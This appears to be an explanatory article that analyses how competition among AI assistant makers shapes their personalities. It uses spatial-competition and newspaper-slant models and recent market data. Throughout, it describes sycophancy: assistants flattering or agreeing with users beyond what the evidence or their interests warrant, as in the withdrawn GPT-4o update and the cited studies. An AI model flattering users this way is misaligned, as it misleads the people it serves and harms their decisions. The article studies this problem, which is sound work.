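# Market competition over AI model personalities and the risk of pandering equilibria

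## How AI companies choose and sell a personality

AI assistants are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the most widely used, followed by Google's Gemini and, on most counts, Anthropic's Claude. They differ in ability and in personality, meaning an assistant's stable manner across conversations: how warm, flattering and blunt it is, how readily it disagrees, and whether it leans politically. Companies choose these personalities while competing for users.

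Suppose a user writes that she is about to leave her job to open a café, with enough savings for four months of rent, and asks what the assistant thinks. A flattering assistant replies that the plan is brave and that her passion will carry it through. A neutral one lists reasons for and against leaving now but gives no verdict. A blunt one replies that four months is too little and that she should keep her job until she has saved a year's rent. All three could run on the same underlying model. The reply she enjoys most may not be the one that helps her most, and she has little way of telling when she asks.

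### Sycophancy and warmth

The flattering café reply is an example of sycophancy, which means agreeing with, praising or validating a user more than the evidence or the user's interests warrant. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, give a similar definition and sort sycophancy by what the assistant endorses. The café reply endorses a judgement. An assistant endorses a false factual claim when it gives way to a user who insists on a wrong date, and it endorses a feeling when it hears one side of a quarrel and calls the user's anger wholly justified. Sycophancy differs from error, because a reply can be entirely accurate and still mislead by including only the facts that please the user. The word implies a motive when applied to people, such as gaining a promotion, but Du and colleagues trace the behaviour in models to training data, training objectives and design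 choices.

A company can make its assistant less sycophantic without making it colder, because warmth and politeness are matters of tone. A warm assistant can congratulate the user on her menu and still tell her that four months is too short, while a cold one can be sycophantic by telling her in five words that the plan is sound. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) separated tone from sycophancy in its experiments by giving identical instructions on tone to three assistants, one set up to affirm users' views, one to stay impartial and one to question those views.

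### How a company sets the manner

A company first trains a language model to predict the next word in a large body of text. At that stage the model has no consistent style and can continue a sermon as readily as a forum argument. The company then trains it on example answers that staff and contractors write or select, which makes it more likely to answer in the same style. If the examples tend to open with a compliment, the model's answers will too.

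After that, companies use reward signals, which are scores used in training to make some responses more likely than others. In one common method, people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their picks, and its predictions serve as scores for many more answers. Scores also come from users. OpenAI says in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a post about the flattering ChatGPT update it withdrew in April 2025, that it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to shape its models. If people click approval a little more often when a reply agrees with them, training on those clicks favours agreement and can produce sycophancy that no one intended.

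Companies also write down how they want their models to behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec and Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude. These documents affect a model only through training and instructions, by guiding the people and programs that write examples and score answers. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as the starting point and user feedback as one way of teaching a model to apply it. This creates a practical difficulty when users give better feedback to praise than to the candour the document calls for.

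Companies and users can also adjust a model's personality after training. The company writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that is placed before every conversation and usually hidden from the user. Rewording this prompt is far quicker than retraining the model. Users can give standing instructions of their own, such as "do not praise me", and some products let them choose from a menu of ready-made personalities.

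These settings let one model take on many personalities, whereas a printed newspaper gives every reader the same edition. OpenAI conceded that a single default could not suit the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week. The default still matters, because anyone who never opens the settings gets it. Users who do open them can ask for criticism or for praise.

### What kind of trait is agreeableness?

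Economists distinguish between vertical and horizontal differentiation. Products are vertically differentiated when they differ in a trait that all buyers rank the same way at equal prices, such as an AI model's accuracy. They are horizontally differentiated when they differ in a trait on which buyers disagree about what is best, such as a formal or chatty tone. Competing companies all have reason to offer more of a trait that everyone wants, until it costs too much. Where tastes differ, companies can offer different versions of the trait and each keep some customers.

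Agreeableness doesn't fit neatly under either heading, but it looks like a horizontal trait with a majority on one side. In the last of their studies, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly with the affirming, impartial and questioning assistants, unlabelled and in random order, and then pick the one they would most want to keep talking to. The affirming assistant won 54.6% of the choices, well above the third expected by chance. But more than four in ten people chose one of the others, and those who picked the questioning assistant were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

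Users' own accounts also show that they disagree about sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examined posts and comments from the second half of 2025 in a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some posters were exasperated by the praise at the top of every answer. Others, often people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation, sought affirmation. Because people choose whether to post on the forum, the study gives little evidence of how many users hold each view.

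A user might welcome praise in any single reply but, after months of it, wish she had heard more criticism. In a three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned people to one of the three assistants or to none, and had those with an assistant discuss personal matters with it every other day. By the end, users of the affirming assistant reported slightly lower satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than users of the impartial one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Yet they consistently rated their conversations as more helpful and felt better after them. Their ratings showed no sign of regret, and a company watching only those ratings would have seen a product that people liked. If the pattern holds over longer periods, agreeableness wins approval reply by reply while making users less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, where they do not think to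 look for its effects.

### The market in late 2026

Besides OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the main providers are Microsoft (Copilot), Meta (Meta AI), Elon Musk's xAI (Grok) and the Chinese firm DeepSeek. Smaller companies such as Character.AI sell companions, whose personality is most of the product. About half of American adults use chatbots and roughly a quarter do so daily, according to a Pew Research Center survey reported in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

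Market shares depend heavily on what one counts. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) reports estimates of worldwide web visits to seven assistants, leaving out mobile apps and Meta AI. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* uses data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower to give shares of individual users worldwide. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, asked 1,999 American users which assistant they relied on for most of their tasks. Ipsos (2026) asked 2,021 American adults, including non-users, which services they had used in the past week.

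| Measure | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web visits, worldwide, October 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% | Momentic |
| Individual users, worldwide, end of May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | PYMNTS |
| Main assistant of US users, June 2026 | 58% | 25% | 7% | Zou |
| US adults who used it in the past week, March 2026 | 31% | 21% | 3% | Ipsos |

ChatGPT leads on every measure and Gemini comes second. Third place is less clear. In the Ipsos survey, Copilot (11%) and Meta AI (8%) were both ahead of Claude. ChatGPT's lead grows when app sessions are counted along with web sessions. The firm Graphite estimated that, by this combined count, ChatGPT had more than 81% of activity across six services in September 2026 (EconoTimes, *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions*, 2026).

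ChatGPT's lead is strong but not fixed. According to Momentic, its share of web visits fell from 76.5% in February 2025 to 53.7% in May 2026, then partly recovered. Some users switch for reasons unrelated to ability. In *State of AI 2026*, Huang (2026) describes a surge of Americans uninstalling ChatGPT in March 2026, after OpenAI made an agreement with the Department of War. Many of them appeared to switch to Claude.

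The main providers offer a free tier and charge for heavier use or stronger models. Ipsos found that 4% of American adults paid for ChatGPT themselves, about one for every eight who had used it that week. Most users already pay nothing, so a company cannot lower its price to win back those who dislike its assistant's personality. It has to compete on the product, including its personality, and it earns money from free users only if they later subscribe or see advertising.

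Multi-homing, or using several competing providers at once, could act as a check on flattery because a second assistant offers a second opinion. Estimates of how common it is vary by sample. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, found that 82.4% of 170 respondents used two or more assistants, but they recruited mainly through technology forums. In Zou's broader sample, four in five users had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% relied on different ones for different tasks. Even that may be high, because a quarter of the ChatGPT users in her online panel paid for it personally, about twice the rate implied by the Ipsos figures, which suggests that her panel was keener than the general public. Ipsos's answers add up to about 1.7 services per user in a week, including people who had only read a Gemini summary above their search results.

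Another reason not to rely too heavily on multi-homing is that Zou counted people who use one assistant for coding, say, and another for personal advice. These users see only one answer to each question, so they don't learn whether a rival would have disagreed. Some of the Reddit users whom Noshin and colleagues studied did catch ChatGPT flattering them, but they did it by deliberately putting the same prompt to Claude or Gemini.

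Businesses, the other large group of buyers, add AI suppliers more than they replace them. Ramp, a corporate card and expense company, tracks spending at more than 50,000 American firms. In April 2026 about half of them paid for some AI product, 34.4% paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026). Ramp's economist, Kharazian (2026), had reported in February that 16% paid both companies, double the share of a year before. Large organisations seem even more likely to use several providers. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites surveys in which the share of enterprises using three or more families of models rose from 68% to 81%, while only 11% of teams changed provider in a year.

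Business buyers may reward different things than individual users do. A firm that buys an assistant to write software can see whether the software runs, and it loses money if the assistant praises a faulty program. But the manager who signs the contract is often not the employee who uses the assistant.

### What a pandering equilibrium would look like

An equilibrium is a state in which no firm gains by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. In a pandering equilibrium, firms tell users what they like to hear, although users would be better off if all firms were more honest. For example, two companies might both give the café owner the flattering reply. If one switched to the honest reply and lost more users than it attracted, it would switch back. Its rival would do no better by switching, so both would keep flattering users, and people would keep opening cafés with only four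 months' rent saved.

A market is in a pandering equilibrium only if honesty is unprofitable for a firm that tries it alone and users are worse off than they would be if every firm were honest. A flattering assistant is not enough to establish either condition. The company may be flattering users by mistake, in which case it would gain by correcting itself, or users may be getting harmless comfort that they want and understand.

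The simplest version of the fear is that competition pushes all the main assistants to a similar, high level of sycophancy. Similar levels of flattery across rival models would be some evidence for this, but a shared flaw in training methods would explain them equally well. Better evidence would be a company that made its assistant more candid, changed nothing else, and lost users to its rivals, together with signs that those users were worse off for switching. A candid assistant that kept or gained customers would count against the fear.

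Political polarization would require companies to give their assistants opposing slants, meaning systematic departures from the evidence in a direction each company's audience or owner favours, and to attract the users who share them. To establish this, researchers would need to find assistants erring in opposite directions on the same factual questions, users choosing among them by party, and those users' beliefs drifting further apart as a result. A political lean in one model falls well short of that, since it may come from the training text and users may pay no attention to it.

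The remaining fear is niche capture, in which a firm serves a small group of people so attached to one personality that they hardly respond to rivals. Strong evidence of this would be customers who use nothing else and stay when the price rises or a better competitor arrives. Angry protests when a company withdraws a personality are weaker evidence, because people may protest and then accept a substitute. Gottfried and colleagues found that one in ten American adults used chatbots for emotional support, and fewer for companionship, which gives some indication of how many people might be open to this kind of attachment.

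## A worked model: two assistants choosing how agreeable to be

Economists use models of spatial competition to study how firms choose a product's character. In these models, firms pick positions on a line of tastes, and buyers weigh how close a product is to their taste against its price. Here the line runs from 0 to 1. A user at 0 wants pure bluntness, a user at 1 wants constant agreement, and everyone else falls in between. Each company picks one position for its assistant's default personality. The blunt reply to the café owner sits near 0, the neutral one near the middle and the flattering one near 1.

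The approach goes back to Hotelling's *Stability in Competition* (1929). Hotelling began with two shops on a street, then pointed out that distance could stand for any quality on which tastes differ. In his example, two cider merchants are side by side, and one sells a sweeter cider than the other. A customer who gets cider sourer than she likes is worse off, much as if she had walked to a more distant shop.

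### Free assistants

Suppose first that both assistants are free, everyone uses one of them, and each user picks the one closer to her taste. Tastes are spread evenly along the line. Company A starts at 0.3 and company B at 0.8. The user halfway between them, at 0.55, is indifferent, so A gets the 55% of users below her and B gets the other 45%.

B can do better by moving towards A. At 0.4 it would keep everyone to its right and win some of the users between it and A, for a total of 65%. A would then gain by moving just past B, and the two would keep passing each other until both were at 0.5. At that point each has half the users and neither can gain by moving. A company that moved from 0.5 to 0.6, for instance, would keep only the 45% of users above 0.55.

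Both companies settle at the median, the position with half the users on either side. Fournier, Van der Straeten and Weibull (2020), in *Spatial competition with unit-demand functions*, note that this result holds for any distribution of tastes and however fast users' dislike of a mismatch grows with distance. If half of all users want an agreeableness of 0.7 or more, both companies settle at 0.7. A company that moved down to 0.5 would keep only the users below 0.6, who are fewer than half, and one that moved up to 0.8 would keep only those above 0.75.

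So demand skewed towards agreement produces two similar, fairly agreeable assistants. Neither company moves all the way to 1, because it would lose users in the middle to its rival. A user at 0.1 finds both assistants far too agreeable, but she still uses one of them, so neither company gains by making its assistant blunter to suit her. Hotelling saw the same pattern in American politics, where the Democrats could move towards the Republican position on tariffs without fear of losing committed free-traders, who had no better alternative.

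In an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, a small majority preferred the affirming assistant. This suggests that the median lies on the agreeable side, though the experiment can't place it on a scale. Even with the median at 0.7, the outcome is not yet a pandering equilibrium, because users get roughly what the median user wants and nothing so far implies that what they want is bad for them. The outcome is still wasteful, because the two companies offer one personality when they could offer two.

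#### More than two companies

With three companies, this pattern no longer holds. If all three stood at the median, each would have a third of the users, and any of them could take nearly half by moving slightly to one side. If they spread out, the outer two would gain by moving toward the middle one, which would then move to the far side of one of them. *From Hotelling to Load Balancing* (Feldotto, Lenzner and colleagues, 2019) shows that when tastes are evenly spread, no arrangement of three companies is stable, because at least one can always raise its share by 28% or more by moving.

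Four companies can settle, two at 1/4 and two at 3/4, with a quarter of the users each. If one of the pair at 1/4 moves into the gap between the pairs, it gets half of that gap, which is still a quarter of the line. If it moves outwards past either pair, it gets less than a quarter. It has no reason to move, and neither do the others. Users can now choose between a blunter and a more agreeable assistant, although four companies at 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8 would halve the average distance between a user and her assistant.

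*The Principle of Minimum Differentiation Reconsidered* (Eaton and Lipsey, 1975), which derives this solution, warns that results for evenly spread tastes do not carry over to other distributions. If most users have tastes near 0.7, more competitors may still bring more variety, but we can't use the pairs at the quarter points to predict where it would appear.

#### Users who would rather use nothing

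People who dislike every assistant on offer can also go without one. Fournier and colleagues model this by letting users reject any assistant beyond a certain distance from their taste. Suppose two companies are both at the middle and one takes a small step towards 1. It gains a strip of users as wide as the step at its outer edge and loses a strip half as wide in the middle. When tastes are symmetric around a single peak, the company gains users overall if users at the outer edge are more than half as common as users at the peak. So companies separate when users are picky or tastes are widely spread, and stay together otherwise.

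If tastes are evenly spread and users reject any assistant more than 0.25 from their own taste, two companies at 0.5 would each serve only 25% of users. If one moved to 0.75, it would serve 37.5%. If the other then moved to 0.25, each would serve half the users, and everyone would have an assistant they could tolerate. *Hotelling Games with Random Tolerance Intervals* (Cohen and Peleg, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion when tolerance varies randomly among users. With three or more companies, any equilibrium in its model has equal gaps between neighbours.

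A different kind of randomness draws sellers together. Cohen and Peleg describe an earlier model by De Palma and colleagues in which buyers sometimes skip the nearest seller for reasons of their own, and all the sellers return to the centre. Many people choose an assistant out of habit, because it came with their phone, or because a colleague recommended it. The more these reasons determine people's choices, the less a company gains from a distinctive personality, and the closer several companies may stay to the centre.

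### Paid assistants

The next version of the model adds a monthly subscription price. Hotelling's model also had prices, and he believed that sellers would still crowd together. He assumed that the discount needed to make up for a mismatch rises in proportion to distance, which causes a problem he overlooked. If B is between A and a group of users, every user in that group needs the same discount to choose A, set by the gap between the two firms. Once A undercuts B by slightly more than that, they all switch at once. When the firms are close together, a small price cut is enough to win the whole group, so undercutting is tempting and no pair of prices is stable.

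d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse (1979), in *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"*, showed that two firms placed symmetrically under Hotelling's assumptions have stable prices only if each stays in its own outer quarter of the line. Pitchik and Osborne (1987), in *Equilibrium in Hotelling's Model of Spatial Competition*, also found that stable prices exist for only a limited set of positions. Hotelling's argument therefore cannot show that paid products converge on the centre.

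To get a model with an answer, d'Aspremont and colleagues changed one assumption, setting the mismatch cost at t times the square of the distance between a user and her assistant. If t is 12 dollars a month, a user half the line away from her assistant bears a cost of 3 dollars a month, and a user the full length of the line away bears 12.

#### How far apart, and at what price

The companies choose positions first and prices afterwards, so the prices have to be worked out first. Put A at position a and B at position z, further to the right. A user at x is indifferent between them when price plus mismatch cost is the same for both:

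pA + t(x − a)² = pB + t(z − x)²

Solving for x gives the boundary between the two groups of customers:

x = (a + z)/2 + (pB − pA) / (2t(z − a))

Everyone to the left of x subscribes to A. If A raises its price by one dollar, it loses 1/(2td) of all users, where d = z − a is the distance between the companies. A therefore loses more users when its rival is more similar. With t = 12, it loses about 4% of all users when the companies are at opposite ends and about 8% when they are at 1/4 and 3/4.

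Suppose the positions are symmetric, so that each company has half the users. A company that raises its price by one dollar earns an extra dollar from each user who stays, but loses the price p on each user who leaves. The two effects balance when 1/2 = p/(2td), which gives p = td, the mismatch cost multiplied by the distance between the companies. Because d'Aspremont and colleagues set production costs to zero, this price is also the markup. A constant cost per user would raise both prices by the same amount and leave profits unchanged.

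The table gives the results, in dollars a month, for t = 12 dollars and evenly spread tastes. Each company's profit is divided by the number of users in the whole market.

| Positions | Markup | Profit of each company | Average mismatch cost | Markup plus mismatch cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 12.00 | 6.00 | 1.00 | 13.00 |
| 1/4 and 3/4 | 6.00 | 3.00 | 0.25 | 6.25 |
| Both at 1/2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

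Each company chooses only its own position, so higher profits at the ends do not prove that the companies will move there. If they start at 1/4 and 3/4 and A alone moves to 0, A's share falls from 50% to about 46% because it has moved away from the middle. But B is now a more distant rival, so A's price rises from 6.00 to 8.25 dollars and its profit from 3.00 to 3.78. B then has the same reason to move to 1. Once both are at the ends, neither company gains by returning alone to its starting point, because its share would rise to 54% but its price would fall to 9.75 dollars and its profit from 6.00 to 5.28.

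d'Aspremont and colleagues prove this for every pair of positions. A move towards the rival always wins customers and always starts a price fight that costs more than the customers are worth. The result is maximum differentiation, with one assistant as blunt as possible and the other as agreeable as possible.

#### What users would choose

Total mismatch cost is lowest when the assistants are at 1/4 and 3/4, as Hotelling had already shown for costs that rise in proportion to distance. If both assistants are free to use, competition puts them both in the middle. If the companies compete on price, they move to the ends. In this example, the average mismatch cost is four times the minimum in both cases, because the assistants are too alike in the first and too different in the second.

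Users would rank the three arrangements differently if they also counted the subscription price. They do best when both companies choose the middle, because competition between identical products pushes the price down to cost, and that saving far outweighs the poorer fit. A wider choice of personalities can therefore leave users worse off if companies use it to charge more. The markup transfers money from users to companies rather than wasting it, but it gives companies a reason to differentiate their assistants even when doing so doesn't serve users better.

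Two features of the AI market weaken that motive. First, most people use a free tier, where a company has no markup to protect, so companies still have an incentive to move towards the median for these users. Second, companies can change a chatbot's personality quickly. D'Aspremont and colleagues assume that a firm commits to a position before it sets a price, which fits a factory better than a chatbot that can be given a new manner by rewording its system prompt. If prices stay fixed while personalities change from week to week, each company chooses its position at a given price, and under Fournier and colleagues' result for fixed, equal prices, both return to the median.

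### Capability and other traits

Some traits other than agreeableness, such as accuracy, are vertical. *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (Shaked and Sutton, 1982) explains why a company may prefer not to offer the most accurate assistant it can. In its model, firms decide whether to enter a market, then choose a quality, then set a price. Buyers agree on which product is best, but richer buyers will pay more for it.

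If two firms offer the same quality, each undercuts the other until the price falls to cost. If one offers lower quality, it can sell cheaply to poorer buyers while its rival charges richer buyers more, and both make a profit. When the two qualities are fairly close, the higher-quality firm's revenue is proportional to the gap between them. If the lower-quality firm closes half the gap, it halves its rival's revenue and cuts its own by slightly more than half. It therefore chooses to stay behind, even though better quality would cost it nothing.

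This arrangement no longer works if a third firm enters. Shaked and Sutton assume that the richest buyer has between two and four times the income of the poorest. Competition between the two best products then lowers their prices so far that even the poorest buyer would not take a third, worse product for free. No firm wants to be the worst of three, so all of them choose the top quality and profits disappear. Firms that foresee this stay out, and only two enter. A wider range of incomes leaves room for more firms, and there are already about seven main providers of AI assistants, more than these assumptions allow. The reason to avoid a close match still applies wherever companies charge for quality.

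#### Which trait do companies differ on?

*Competition in Multi-characteristics Spaces* (Irmen and Thisse, 1996) shows that when products have several traits, two firms differ as much as possible on the trait that matters most to buyers, as in d'Aspremont and colleagues' model, and match each other on all the rest, as Hotelling expected. This holds if the leading trait matters enough.

*The Max-Min-Min Principle of Product Differentiation* (Ansari, Economides and Steckel, 1996) analyzes the case of two traits and evenly spread tastes. Its reasoning combines the free and paid cases above. Once the firms are at opposite ends of one trait, they have already avoided a price war. On the other trait, a firm that moves toward the middle gains more from extra customers than it loses through lower prices.

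Suppose the leading trait is the kind of work an assistant does best, with software at one end and writing at the other, and a full mismatch on it costs a user 12 dollars a month. A full mismatch on agreeableness costs 4 dollars. The ratio of 4 to 12, about 0.33, is below the threshold of 0.406 that Ansari and colleagues calculated, so only one outcome is possible. One company specialises in software and the other in writing, both charge a markup of 12 dollars, and both make their assistants moderately agreeable. If a full mismatch on agreeableness cost 6 dollars instead, a second outcome would become possible, in which the assistants had identical skills but were at opposite extremes of agreeableness. Each company's markup would then be only 6 dollars, so both would prefer to differ in skills.

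Ansari and colleagues therefore warn anyone who studies real markets that an observer who measures only a trait on which firms match will conclude that the firms do not differ at all. Two companies may offer equally flattering assistants but compete by being good at different things. An observer who found similar flattery in both assistants could infer little about how strongly personality matters to users, except that something else matters more.

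Overall capability needs a different model, since no user prefers the less capable assistant at the same price. Neven and Thisse (1989), in *Choix des produits*, combine a vertical trait (quality) with a horizontal one (variety) and again find that two firms separate on one and match on the other. If the range of possible quality is wide compared with the range of tastes, the firms offer the same variety at very different qualities. If it is narrow, both offer the best quality and differ as much as they can in variety. *Horizontal and vertical differentiation*, by dos Santos Ferreira and Thisse, finds the same trade-off in an older two-seller model, where firms far apart in variety choose similar quality and firms close together choose different quality.

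For assistants, this means personality matters more to competition as capability matters less. While one company can be far ahead, the leader sells a better model, the follower sells a cheaper one, and both can use the same broadly acceptable manner. When every serious competitor can reach much the same level of capability, manner is one of the few remaining differences that can keep them out of a price war. Progress that lets rivals catch up would then make assistants' personalities more varied, at least among the paid ones.

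### A trait that users like now and regret later

In every model so far, users know what is good for them. A user who chooses an agreeable assistant wants agreement, and companies fail her only by offering an assistant too far from her taste or charging too much. Flattery is more worrying because it pleases the user now and harms her later. For example, a user whose business plan was flattered may open a café that closes after four months. The example below uses invented numbers to show how this delay changes the model.

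Let s be an assistant's level of sycophancy, and suppose all users are alike. When a user chooses an assistant, she perceives its value as 0.6s − s²/2, because she likes a little flattery but finds too much cloying. Its actual value to her, after the consequences, is 0.2s − s²/2. A little flattery still helps her, perhaps by keeping up her spirits, but much less than she believes.

Assistants are free, and users pick the one with the highest perceived value. Perceived value is greatest at s = 0.6, where its slope, 0.6 − s, is zero, so companies choose that level. True value is greatest at s = 0.2.

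| Level of sycophancy | Perceived value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.18 | −0.06 |

The result is a pandering equilibrium. Each user is 0.08 worse off than at the best level, and would have been better off with no sycophancy at all, but a company that moved alone to 0.2 would offer a perceived value of 0.10 against its rival's 0.18 and lose every user.

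Adding more firms doesn't change the outcome, because a tenth company would face the same users with the same mistaken perception and would also have to choose 0.6 to win any of them. Charging for the product doesn't change it either. Competition between identical assistants at 0.6 drives their price down to cost, so a candid company could win users only by charging less than cost.

Users overrate each unit of flattery by 0.4, and the loss is half the square of that number, or 0.08. If they overrated it by only 0.2, companies would choose s = 0.4 and the loss would fall by three quarters, to 0.02. Even partial information about later effects would therefore help users a good deal.

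Competition can help once some users, say 30%, see the true value. Two companies at 0.6 each have half the market, so neither would give that up to serve the 30%. With three companies, each has a third, which is still more than 30%. With four, each has only a quarter, so one of them gains by becoming candid and taking all the informed users. It has to move to 0.2, because if it stopped at 0.5, a rival could take those users by going lower. The other three keep flattering the remaining 70%, so adding a fourth company helps only the users who already saw the true value.

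### Which assumptions lead to which fear

Both assistants will flatter users under a few conditions, mainly that the assistants are free and the median user likes agreement. The flattery is harmful only if users also misjudge its later effects and too few of them are well enough informed to support a candid rival. The number of companies matters much less than what users can observe, so it is important to know whether people who prefer an agreeable assistant would still prefer it if they saw the consequences.

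The assistants take opposite personalities only when companies charge for them. The same holds if the line represents political lean instead of agreeableness. Mullainathan and Shleifer's model of newspapers uses a similar line. Free assistants would gather around the median user's politics, while paid ones would move apart if subscribers cared most about politics. If users care more about capability than politics, and companies can differ widely in capability, both free and paid assistants should stay near the political centre.

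Niche capture requires a high cost of mismatch, or users who would rather have no assistant than one with the wrong personality. With companies at 0 and 1 and t at 12 dollars, a user at 0 would stay with her assistant until its price reached 24 dollars, twice what its rival charges, while a user in the middle would switch over a difference of a few cents. Doubling t doubles the markup. A company whose users are strongly attached to its assistant's personality can therefore charge them more without improving the product, and it profits from anything that deepens the attachment.

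## Newspapers that confirm readers' beliefs: two economic models

The spatial models above assume that users like agreement, but don't explain why. Two economic models of newspapers from the mid-2000s offer different explanations. In the first, readers enjoy news that confirms what they already believe. In the second, readers want only the truth, but they trust a newspaper more when it agrees with them. In both models, newspapers slant their reports, but a new rival makes them more accurate only in the second.

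### Readers who enjoy agreement

*The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) begins with an example of how newspapers can slant a story without saying anything false. Suppose official figures show unemployment rising from 6.1% to 6.3%. One newspaper warns of a recession, quotes a gloomy economist and prints a photograph of a queue for benefits. Another announces a recovery, quotes a cheerful stock-market strategist and mentions only that the rate rose by 0.2 percentage points. Readers of the two newspapers come away with opposite impressions.

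In the model, a paper receives data d, which equal the truth plus some random error. It adds a slant s and prints d + s. The reader starts with a belief b, which may be wrong. She dislikes slant, because she has to work to find out what really happened, but she also dislikes reports that are far from her belief. The weight χ measures how much she minds slant, and φ measures how much she minds disagreement. Her total displeasure, apart from the price of the paper, is

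χs² + φ(d + s − b)²

If all readers hold the same belief, the paper chooses the slant that makes this sum as small as possible, since a more contented reader will pay more. A small increase in s changes the first term at a rate of 2χs and the second at a rate of 2φ(d + s − b). At the minimum these two rates add up to zero, which gives

s = φ/(χ + φ) × (b − d)

Suppose readers believe that a trade deal created 10,000 jobs (b = 10, in thousands), while the data point to 4,000 (d = 4). If both weights are 1, the slant is half the gap, or 3, and the newspaper prints 7. This causes displeasure of 18 (3² + 3²). An accurate report would cause 36 (6²), because it is 6 away from readers' belief, and a report of 10 would also cause 36, because its slant would be 6. If readers minded slant three times as much as disagreement, the newspaper would slant by 1.5 and print 5.5. If they did not mind disagreement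 at all, it would print 4.

A newspaper with no competitor charges readers everything the report is worth to them. When a second newspaper enters, it chooses the same slant, because any other would please readers less, and the two undercut each other until the price falls to cost. Mullainathan and Shleifer show that the same result holds for any number of competing newspapers, and they expect it on subjects where a country's readers mostly agree, such as a disliked foreign government.

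Readers get the report they like best, so this is a pandering equilibrium only if they overlook the harm of acting on a wrong number. Someone who moves to find work because she read 7 instead of 4 may be worse off, but the model doesn't include such decisions.

### When readers disagree

Readers' beliefs about the economy now range evenly from −1 (most pessimistic) to 1 (most optimistic), and the truth is 0 on average. A single paper slants towards 0 if beliefs are close enough together for it to serve everyone. Two competing papers move away from each other because distance softens price competition, as it does for the paid assistants in d'Aspremont and colleagues' model.

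Those assistants stopped at the ends of the line because their model allowed no positions beyond them. In the newspaper model, a paper can slant towards a belief more extreme than any reader holds, and both papers do. Readers' beliefs run from −1 to 1, while the papers choose −1.5 and 1.5. Each could charge even more by moving further out, but it would lose too many readers in the middle.

The papers' reports are less extreme than the positions they aim at, because the papers still give weight to the data. With both weights at 1 and data of 0, they print −0.75 and 0.75. Even the most optimistic reader would prefer 0.5, so she gets more slant than she wants. She also pays three times the price she would pay if the papers aimed at −0.5 and 0.5, the positions that would suit readers best overall.

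The result holds only if readers in the middle, whom neither paper suits, value news enough to buy one anyway. If they don't, the papers move closer together, possibly to within the range of readers' beliefs. The result also requires price competition, as it did for the paid assistants. Mullainathan and Shleifer point out that a single owner of two papers would offer variety but would not slant either paper beyond the beliefs of the most extreme readers, because the papers would not be competing with each other.

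### The reader who compares all sources

Competition between two newspapers makes each more slanted when readers disagree, but it can help someone who reads both. Mullainathan and Shleifer call this person the conscientious reader. They assume that newspapers slant by leaving out facts, not by inventing them. Suppose three facts reflect well on a president and three reflect badly. If one newspaper omits two of the bad facts and the other omits two of the good ones, anyone who reads both still learns all six.

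If both newspapers favour the president, they omit the same two bad facts, and reading both adds nothing. So a conscientious reader is better informed on subjects that divide the public than on those where everyone agrees. Mullainathan and Shleifer give the example of the Monica Lewinsky affair, in which the left-wing press looked for facts that excused President Clinton and the right-wing press looked for facts that condemned him. A person who followed both could form a fairly complete picture.

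The reader recovers the whole truth only because the two papers choose what to omit by similar rules, so that each prints whatever the other drops. If some facts appear in neither paper, she recovers only part of the truth. She must also read a paper she finds disagreeable, and Mullainathan and Shleifer treat such readers as too rare to affect what papers print.

Xiang and Sarvary (2007), in *News Consumption and Media Bias*, drop that last assumption. They cite surveys in which up to 20% of American news consumers compared outlets with opposite political leanings. In their model, outlets may slant more when more of their customers want the truth. A report has a fixed length, and an outlet that wants to slant must first gather more facts than it can print. Someone who reads two outlets with opposite slants can therefore learn more than they would from two milder ones. But people who read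 only one outlet get a more slanted report.

### Readers who want only the truth

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) models readers who want accurate news and get no enjoyment from having their beliefs confirmed. These readers cannot easily tell which newspapers are accurate. If a newspaper reports that scientists have achieved cold fusion, a reader who thinks this very unlikely will reasonably suspect that the newspaper has poor sources. A newspaper that cares about its reputation may therefore hold back a surprising story even when it believes the story is true.

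An example with invented numbers shows how this leads to slant. Readers think there is a 70% chance that a tax cut created jobs. Half of all newspapers are excellent and always discover and print the truth. The rest are ordinary, and their findings are right 80% of the time. Readers don't know which kind they are reading.

In 100 stories like this one, readers expect an excellent paper to report new jobs 70 times and no new jobs 30 times. An ordinary paper that printed whatever it found would report new jobs 62 times and no new jobs 38 times, because it would miss 14 of the 70 successes and wrongly report 6 of the 30 failures as successes. A report of no new jobs therefore slightly suggests that the paper is ordinary. After such a report, a reader puts the chance that her paper is excellent at 30/(30 + 38), or 44%. After a report of new jobs, she puts it at 70/(70 + 62), or 53%.

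An ordinary paper can therefore improve its reputation by reporting new jobs when it found none. It can't do this every time, because readers would come to expect it and would then take any report of no new jobs as proof of an excellent paper. In equilibrium, it reports new jobs in 8 of every 38 cases where it found none, so its reports divide 70 to 30, like an excellent paper's. Readers then learn nothing about its quality from either report, so its reputation stays at 50% despite the slant, while the accuracy of its reports falls from 80% to about 78%.

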